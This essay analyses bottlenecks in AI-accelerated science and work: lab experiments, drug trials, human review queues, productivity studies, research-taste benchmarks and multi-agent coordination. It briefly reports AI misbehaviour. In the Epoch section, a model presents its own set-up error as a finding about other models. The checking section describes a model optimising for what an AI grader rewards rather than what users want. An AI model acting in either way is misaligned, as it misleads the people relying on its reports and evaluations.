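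Conventional software might well have missed the pattern. It sorts sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it passes over other anomalies, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. A human expert can notice such anomalies but cannot read billions of sequences. The agents therefore did a kind of selection that had previously needed a person.

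Laboratory work has established much less about the system than the announcement's comparison with CRISPR might suggest. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up to 8 per cent of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on these RNAs. Its function was still unknown in early October, about two weeks after the announcement. Determining it will take more experiments, which the agents cannot speed up by reading more DNA.

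The discovery also led to a dispute over credit. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

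That reply addresses whether the Copenhagen team's idea could have reached the agents or Anthropic's biologists, but not how much people guided the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "only high-level direction from our scientists", and Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude recognised the repeats directly from the DNA. Transcripts can show what the agents did, but not how people arrived at the instructions. Biologists already knew that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded beside them, so asking for new systems of this kind gave the agents a promising place to look. Even by Anthropic's account, people supplied the goal and at least part of the plan. If the two teams found the pattern independently, that is some evidence that it matters biologically, regardless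 of who deserves the credit.

### A year for every patient

Drug trials are slower still. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI. The company says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause.

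金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes the design. Insilico plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and randomly assign them to the drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. The main measure is how quickly forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out, declines over 52 weeks. The trial also aims to find out whether the drug gives a worthwhile benefit to more patients, over a longer period, than in the earlier Phase 2a trial.

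Even if all 320 patients started on the same day, the full results would take a year. Recruitment, analysis and regulatory review add more time, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. None of this depends on how quickly AI found the molecule. The trial has to last long enough for the disease to progress differently in the two groups and for side effects to appear.

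Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven to test. Cutting the design time to a single day would reduce the total from ten years to about seven, and designing it even faster could save at most one more day. Better designs could still help by failing less often. If one candidate in five passed its trials instead of one in ten, a company would have to test an average of five for each success instead of ten, though each trial would take just as long. It is too early to tell from rentosertib whether AI improves those odds, because the drug's Phase 3 trial has only just begun.

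### Getting more from each experiment

Simulation can replace some slow tests with fast, less accurate ones. A program might predict how well thousands of proteins bind, so that researchers only have to make the most promising few. A long search tends to find candidates that the simulation overrates, as with AlphaEvolve's scoring functions, so researchers still have to test the best candidates in the laboratory.

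Automated laboratories shorten the loop in another way. Robots carry out experiments and return the data to the software that plans the next ones. Li's examples are Coscientist, which does chemistry, and A-Lab, which makes materials. Robots can work overnight and reduce the wait between steps, but they cannot make a reaction run or a cell grow faster. Li also points to the high cost of engineering the experiments, interpreting the results and checking that others can reproduce them. Making a target material also does not show that the material is new or useful.

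The third option is to choose experiments better, and its effects have been measured. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Claude ran publicly available specialist models that propose protein structures, choose amino-acid sequences and predict how the proteins will fold together with their targets. It decided where on each target to aim, improved the designs over several rounds on the computer and chose which ones to send for testing. This is close to the combination that the thesis describes, in which narrow models supply the specialised ability and another part plans and selects, but here the other part is a general model instead of a person.

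People wrote a long initial prompt, then mostly approved access requests and kept the computers running. Each design session lasted 24 or 48 hours, while the laboratory tests take weeks. Two outside companies tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them bound, with successes against 14 of the 15 targets. When each model worked on all its targets in one session, 22.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's designs bound, as did 26.7 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's. The rate rose to 35.1 per cent when Mythos Preview had a separate session for each target. The typical rate in such campaigns is 10 to 15 per cent.

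If designs succeeded independently, a team with a 12.5 per cent success rate would have to test 23 of them for a 95 per cent chance of at least one binder. At 35.1 per cent, seven would be enough. Testing fewer designs saves money, but not necessarily time, because a laboratory may be able to test 23 proteins in the same batch as seven. The higher success rate saves weeks only when a worse batch would have failed completely and required another round. Success rates also varied between targets, from zero to 90 per cent, so a good average doesn't guarantee a usable result for any particular target. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein was a confirmed success.

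The comparison with typical campaigns is uncontrolled, because other teams had different targets and budgets, and researchers had already studied most of Claude's targets extensively. A fairer comparison is RBX1, a protein that was also the target of a public design competition. Mythos Preview's success rate on RBX1 was 40 per cent, against 3.7 per cent for the competition's participants. But Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on a powerful AI chip for that target, which some participants may not have had. Nobody gave a human expert the same tools and budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Claude's choices.

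Some of the delay in a laboratory comes from waiting for people to get to the next step, and software can remove that sort of delay. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two routine chemical analyses that a contract laboratory had run. The instruments take minutes to make such measurements. Claude returned its results in 23 and 19 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. The laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its staff spent about two minutes processing each spectrum of one kind. Most of those four days probably went on waiting for staff.

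### Whether agents learn from their results

When a result takes weeks to arrive, ignoring it wastes those weeks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents use their evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes. The sample was limited, which penalised wasted experiments.

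They ran three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) under each of two scaffolds. One had the model write its reasoning and commands as a single stream of text, and the other had it issue commands in a structured format. Agents did well on guided procedures and worse on open-ended inquiry. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 per cent on the hardest versions of the ion task and of a task that required working out a molecule's structure.

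To separate the effects, Ríos-García and colleagues measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each area with separate questions. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these measurements, the task, the scaffold and how fully the agent's tools were described. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

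They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. Its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on 25 runs. The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it in 68 per cent of runs, stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53 per cent, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26 per cent. Not every run needed such a revision, because an agent may be right the first time or may be following a procedure that involves no hypothesis. But agents still ignored evidence in 60 per cent of the runs that called for hypotheses.

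When Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents one or two steps from an earlier successful run, success rates rose on the easier tasks, which had a set procedure. On the ion and molecule tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. An agent that needs this much help adds little to a human partner, who would have to do most of the investigation first.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Both scaffolds were simple and differed mainly in how the model expressed its commands. The experiment also counted tools as part of the task and gave every agent the same ones, so the 1.5 per cent excludes any benefit from better tools. That benefit can be large. Anthropic describes a team that asked several research agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database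 of viruses. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable data sets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent once the team added a tool that retrieved the data by fixed rules.

The models in the study also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use evidence better. In the chemical analysis, Claude Opus 5 first reported that four peaks had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work and found that only two had. This single example comes from the model's developer and doesn't show how often the model corrects such errors. Giving an agent a retrieval tool doesn't make it revise its conclusions. A scaffold might do more by requiring the agent to write down what it expects before each experiment and compare that with the result, but Ríos-García and colleagues did not test such a scaffold.

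## Human speed, attention and judgment as the limit

An agent that designs a protein has to wait for laboratory results, but in software and other work that a computer can test, agents more often wait for a person. That person may be slow, may have too much to read, or may be the only one who can tell a good result from a bad one. A faster model doesn't solve all of these problems, and it gives an overloaded reviewer even more to read.

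### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a project that people used to do alone and now share with AI. Let h be the share of the original working time that stays human, and let AI do the rest s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

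1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people still do 10 hours of a 100-hour project, and AI does the rest 100 times as fast as people did. The other 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 hours and finishes about 9 times as fast as before. Even if AI took no time, the 10 human hours would remain, so the project could never finish more than 10 times as fast.

| Human share | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
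| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

With a human share of 10 per cent, making the AI 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 times speeds up the whole task only slightly. Halving the human share nearly doubles the overall speed.

The formula assumes that the human and AI parts happen one after the other. A person with several projects can start the next one while agents work on the previous one. Each project still takes at least 10 hours, but the person finishes ten times as many as before, which is the full limit.

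A more doubtful assumption is that AI creates no new work for people. Someone has to write the instructions and read the results, and neither job existed when one person did everything. If this work takes a share v of the original time, the gain is 1 / (h + v + (1 − h)/s). With v at 10 per cent, the gain in the example falls from 9.2 to 4.8. If the new work takes as much time as AI saves, there is no gain.

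Nobody knows h for most kinds of work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and even correct ratings would not give h, because they don't measure how long each task takes. One task may take five minutes a week and another half the week. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives "No" as the early answer.

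Researchers can also measure human hours directly in an experiment instead of estimating h. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a pilot of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and it compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. But it does suggest that a better model can reduce the human time a job takes as well as the machine time.

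### A queue for one reviewer

Suppose 20 software agents each finish one change an hour, and a reviewer can read four changes an hour. Every hour, 16 changes (80 per cent) go unread or have to wait. If they wait, 128 are in the queue at the end of an eight-hour day, and the reviewer would need four more days to clear them even if the agents stopped.

Queues form well before a reviewer reaches full capacity, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a change's arrival to the reviewer's decision is 1/(m − a) hours, where m is the number of changes the reviewer can read per hour and a is the number that arrive per hour. A reviewer who can read four changes an hour takes an average of one hour to return a decision when three arrive per hour, and five hours when 3.8 arrive.

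Teams can work around this limit in several ways, each with a drawback. Suppose one of the 20 changes each hour is faulty and the reviewer notices every fault in the changes they read.

The reviewer could read four changes at random and let the rest through, but would then miss four faults in five. Sampling is more useful for judging the agents than for catching their mistakes. Over a day, the reviewer would read 32 changes and have an 81 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault. Finding one would be a reason to look harder, but by then most of the day's faults would already be in use.

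An AI reviewer could read every change first and send the person only those that look suspicious. If it flags 80 per cent of the faulty changes and 15 per cent of the good ones, the person receives 3.65 changes an hour, just within their capacity, and the number of missed faults falls from 0.8 to 0.2 an hour. But more than three quarters of the flagged changes would be false alarms, and the person may start approving flagged changes without checking them properly. Catching 80 per cent of the faults also depends on the AI reviewer making different mistakes from the agents that wrote the code.

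The third way is to approve larger units. If the reviewer approves five changes together as one finished feature, they need to make only four decisions an hour. But reading all five changes still takes 75 minutes, so this saves time only if the reviewer reads less of each one. That may be reasonable if good tests cover the details. Grouping changes also means that a rejection may send back four sound changes along with the faulty one.

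### Lapses of attention

Reviewers miss faults even in what they read. Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching a clock hand for an occasional double jump missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in pictures of jumbled objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

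If the effect carries over from scanning pictures to reading code, reviewers will miss a larger share of faults as agents improve and faults become rarer. An AI filter might partly correct this, since in the example it raises the share of faulty changes among those the person reads from 5 to 22 per cent. Planting known faults in the queue would also raise this share, and would show how many of them the reviewer misses.

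Relying on automation may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established case. Pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills, but their minds wander more and they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Supervising an agent requires the same three skills.

The evidence from medicine is weaker. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. But only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues cite large studies of earlier technologies with opposite results, such as classroom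 research in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. Whether AI will erode reviewers' skills in general is still unknown.

### What programmers gain

The best-known randomised trial of AI programming tools found that the tools slowed developers down. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. With AI, tasks took 19 per cent longer (95 per cent interval 2 to 39). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, so much of the time they spent prompting, waiting and reading went on code they didn't use.

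Those tools dated from early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up, in which returning developers finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent sooner, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to work without AI and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR's November pilot avoids this problem by giving every participant a model.

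AI can save one developer time while adding work for another. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more. The core developers, who decide what enters the project, reviewed 6.5 per cent more code, while their own output fell by 19 per cent. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported a similar shift in 2025 from data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes and completed 21 per cent more tasks, but reviews took 91 per cent longer. Teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of this, though longer reviews are what one would expect when more changes queue for human review.

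Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions in September at over 90 per cent. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

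If 45 were a true speed-up of the whole job, the human share could be no more than about 2 per cent under Amdahl's law. That is hard to reconcile with Claude leading only about a quarter of the research and development. More likely, the amount of code has grown much faster than the amount of finished work. Suppose writing code once took 30 per cent of an engineer's time and Claude now does nine tenths of that instantly. The engineer still has to do the other 73 per cent of the old work, so the whole job gets done only about 1.4 times as fast, however many lines Claude produces.

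More code isn't always better, either. Someone has to maintain it, and a program that does the same job in half the lines is usually preferable. A daily count also includes code that replaces last week's code. When code takes less effort to write, engineers sensibly write things that weren't worth writing before, such as a tool they will use once. These are worth less on average than the features a team would have built first, but a count of contributions gives them all the same weight. Choosing the result in advance and counting the human hours it takes, as in METR's pilot, comes closer to measuring value.

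### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standards it sets for employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

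The 65 per cent figure may overstate how much of the job the models did. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones, and someone still had to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. An editor checking only the prose would have missed this, because the error was in the experiment's set-up.

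Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models in the November round did not meet the standard on any task either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would have judged poorly when to ask for help.

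The test is slightly biased towards finding that people are still necessary. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, people will keep coming out ahead on the tasks that remain. The test is good evidence of which work still needs a person, but not of how much of all the work that is.

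### Choosing between research proposals

Someone also has to decide which projects are worth starting. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

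The best model, Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times in 20. If all 19 models in the original test had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60 per cent. But Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its score rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 at the highest. Fable 5 also got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it did badly on the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that on those, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Removing the question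 raised accuracy by 17 points, so part of the gap may be easy to close.

The human figure of 77 per cent describes agreement on clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for strongly confident judgments after discussion, and 77 per cent only when Baig and colleagues kept just the pairs with a large gap in scores. To estimate the 77 per cent, they compared the two proposals' scores, which often came from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. The first round of scoring allowed about six minutes a proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

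Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test shows how well models predict experts' preferences, and the experts could be wrong. It is therefore a poor way to find out whether human judgment improves the work or only delays it. A person's choices improve the work if they lead to better results than a model's would, even if the work has to wait for them. Testing this requires a measure of success that does not depend on what people prefer.

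*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used such a measure on eight problems typical of AI research. A model or a human expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. The score depended on the results and on how much computing the experiments used. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval: 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. A person in the loop would now more likely be a bottleneck for this kind of decision.

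But the problems were fixed in advance, and models seem weaker at finding problems of their own. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. An excellent idea that no one had in 2026 would score badly on that test, so the test may underrate the models.

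On this evidence, people still contribute by choosing questions and recognising what a finding means, but much less by choosing the next experiment once the question is chosen. A research group that requires human approval at every step would use scarce human time on some decisions that a model makes better.

### The economics of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of the whole economy on the reviewer's problem. In its model, what happens to a task depends on the cost of automating it and the cost of checking the result. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of checking falls much less because it depends on people's time and on how long the consequences take to appear. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

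AI use becomes routine in work that is easy both to automate and to check. The first popular AI products were of this kind, since a person can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code within seconds. Work that is easy to automate but too hard to check, such as long projects by agents, is dangerous because competition pushes firms to use the results anyway. Unchecked deployment then grows, and measured output can rise while hidden faults accumulate.

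A firm may skip a worthwhile check if others bear much of the damage from a fault. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a piece of work has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that does $10,000 of damage, and a $100 check would catch it. The expected damage is $200, so the check is worth making. But if customers and others bear 60 per cent of the damage, the firm expects to lose only $80 and saves money by not checking. Making firms liable for all the damage, one of the remedies Catalini and colleagues favour, would correct this.

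Cheaper automation affects that calculation indirectly, by producing more work to check and so making reviewers' time more expensive. Once a check costs more than $200, even a fully liable firm will skip it. The firm should then use the unchecked work only if the benefit exceeds the expected damage.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs deprives future reviewers of training. Senior experts also turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Both effects are plausible but slow.

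The weakest part of the model is its assumption that reliable checking will continue to require people. With Lean and test suites, people already do most of their work at the start, when they decide what a proof must establish or what the software should do. Where such automated checks exist, they get cheaper as computing does, so the gap need not widen.

Using one AI to check another is less reliable. Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence because the two share blind spots, and the evidence on models checking related models supports this warning. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

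However, an imperfect AI reviewer should be compared with the alternative, which for most changes in the queue is no review at all. With random sampling, 0.8 faults an hour escaped. An AI reviewer that caught only half the faults, and passed them to the person along with the same false alarms, would let through 0.5 an hour. Shared blind spots make the AI reviewer less useful than its average suggests, and they do harm if the team responds to having it by cutting human review or giving the agents riskier work.

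The assumption holds best for work that has no written standard, such as deciding whether a question is worth a year of research. Hiring more people to check such work may not help much. Before discussion, the researchers who scored the safety proposals agreed little more often than if they had tossed coins, so a second reviewer would often have reversed the first one's decision.

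## Coordinating many agents and people

A second reviewer is little help if nobody knows which reviewer to believe. People with different skills can help each other more directly, because each can do the part of a job that the other does badly. A programmer who writes badly and a writer who cannot program might together produce a good program and a good manual, though neither could produce both alone. Two programmers who both write badly would finish the code sooner than one, but the manual would still be poor.

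Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they often fail on the same questions. Different models also share many failures. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, adding a second model helped only a third as much as it would have if the two had failed independently. *From AGI to ASI* describes specialisation in today's groups of agents as often superficial, since it may consist only of giving the same general model different instructions. Such groups gain mostly by working in parallel, and it is unclear how much more copies with different prompts can do together than separately.

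### A coder, a writer and a coordinator

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model around the difference between specialists and copies. In their worked example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. They measure a group's competence by averaging its members' skills at each task and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages:

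competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Suppose a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer has the reverse, and a team's score is the harmonic mean of its average skills at the two tasks. The coder alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does the writer. An equal mix of the two averages 5 at both tasks and scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at each task scores 3, which is higher than either person alone but lower than the pair. A thousand copies of the AI also score 3, because adding copies doesn't change the average skill at either task.

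The gain from mixing comes entirely from the harmonic mean, which penalises a group for its weaker skill. With an ordinary average, the coder would score 5 alone, and adding a writer would not change the score. The example therefore fits work that needs both skills at once, such as a program with a manual, but not a set of separate coding and writing jobs.

Competence is only half of the model. The other half is coordination, c, which determines how output changes as a group grows. With m workers, output per worker is

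competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The exponential term is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term combines what workers gain from their colleagues' work with the attention they lose to keeping up with each other. If c is below 1, it shrinks as the group grows. Output per worker is highest when the group has

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

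members. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best group size is 6. Making them more skilled raises their output at every size but leaves the best size where it was.

The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at each task but a c of 0.97.

| Group | Competence | Average c | Best size | Output per person | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coders only | 1.8 | 0.75 | 6 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
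| Coders and writers, half each | 5 | 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| Three coders, three writers, one coordinator | 4.4 | 0.78 | 7 | 13.0 | 91.0 |

A coordinator lowers the team's average skill, and output per person falls slightly. But total output rises by 8.3, while a coordinator working alone would produce only about 2.3. Any test of individuals would rank this person last. (A seventh specialist would add more still, but the example has only twelve of them and they are all in teams already.)

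### When coordination passes 1

The best group size grows very quickly as c approaches 1, from 16.5 at a c of 0.9 to about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive. A group of 10,000 produces about 19 per cent less per worker than a group of 100 when c is 0.95, but about 28 per cent more when c is 1.05. When c is above 1, only demand for a group's output limits its growth, and in a large enough market a single AI firm takes over.

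Imas and colleagues suggest AI could pass this point even though people have not. People have limited attention, cannot put everything they know into a message, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a model can pass each other their complete working notes and pursue the same objective.

Until then, a person who coordinates well can become more valuable relative to one who is good at a task. The example measures pay in multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41. An AI about as capable as the average person working alone lowers these to 2.90 and 1.30. If the AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39. Running more copies now gives a firm more task skill but not better coordination, and a coordinator makes all the copies around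 them more productive. Coordinators gain only relative to specialists, because everyone's pay has fallen. When the AI's own coordination passes 1, some coordinators lose their jobs, while specialists keep theirs in a smaller market.

Under the same model, people could lose their jobs gradually or all at once. In one version, where people can earn as much elsewhere as it costs to run an AI copy, a mixed firm gradually loses its specialists as the AI's skills rise from 3 to 3.3. In another, the AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

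All of this comes from a model. Nobody has observed a coordination score of 0.75 or 0.97, and the 1.75 was chosen for the example. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc" and stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. The model is useful mainly because it distinguishes being good at a task from working well in a large group, since almost all AI benchmarks measure only task performance.

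### What groups of agents have achieved

Imas and colleagues argue that current agents coordinate badly, citing failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent from *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). The systems were unreliable, but the failure rates alone don't show how much of this was due to poor coordination, because a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks.

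A better test compares one agent with several on the same tasks, with the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked independently and the system merged their answers. In the second, a central agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents talked directly to each other. The fourth combined a central agent with direct communication between the agents.

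The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a central agent did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On web browsing, agents that communicated directly with each other did 9.2 per cent better than one agent. On a game that required planning a sequence of steps, every kind of group did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. These are relative changes, so if one agent completed half of the plans, a 70 per cent loss would leave the group completing 15 per cent.

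Part of the loss comes from the equal total computing budget that Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement to make the comparison fair. Each member of a group had less to work with than an agent on its own, and the group used some of its budget on messages. When a task is a sequence of steps, each agent also needs to know what the others have done, and a message leaves out most of it. A group with a larger budget might lose less, but it would then be hard to separate the effect of the extra agents from that of the extra computing.

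By one measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final answer. They grew 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

Groups also helped less when a single agent was already good. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45 per cent, adding agents tended to lower performance. This threshold comes from AI models available in 2025 and from a statistical model that explains a little over a third of the variation, so it is at best a rough guide. The statistical model is better at ranking the arrangements, and it correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

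Larger groups give diminishing returns too. Toby Ord's 2026 paper, cited by Imas and colleagues, estimated that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At that rate, ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. In the worked example's formula, a large group's output also grows roughly as its size raised to a power, c. The example sets c at 0.75 for coders and writers, which is above Ord's range. But Ord's estimate leaves out the value of getting an answer sooner, which is often the main reason to use a group.

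### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the largest example, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a system of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, gives the scale as 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or 13 million tokens per agent. One agent working at the same pace would have needed about 100 years to get through all 130 billion.

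According to the Chinese translation of the interview by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*, Brown nevertheless attributed less than 10 per cent of the achievement to the multi-agent part, and thought the main cause was a very strong general model. Imas and colleagues report this as a statement about "recent frontier breakthroughs", but Brown was talking only about Navier–Stokes.

The figure is also a judgment. Brown said that OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and that a thorough comparison at this scale would cost too much. His opinion carries some weight, because people seldom play down their own field. But it is not clear what a share of the credit means here, because getting an answer in 88 hours required both the strong model and the many agents. A weaker model would probably have failed with any number of agents, and the strong model working alone might have taken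 decades.

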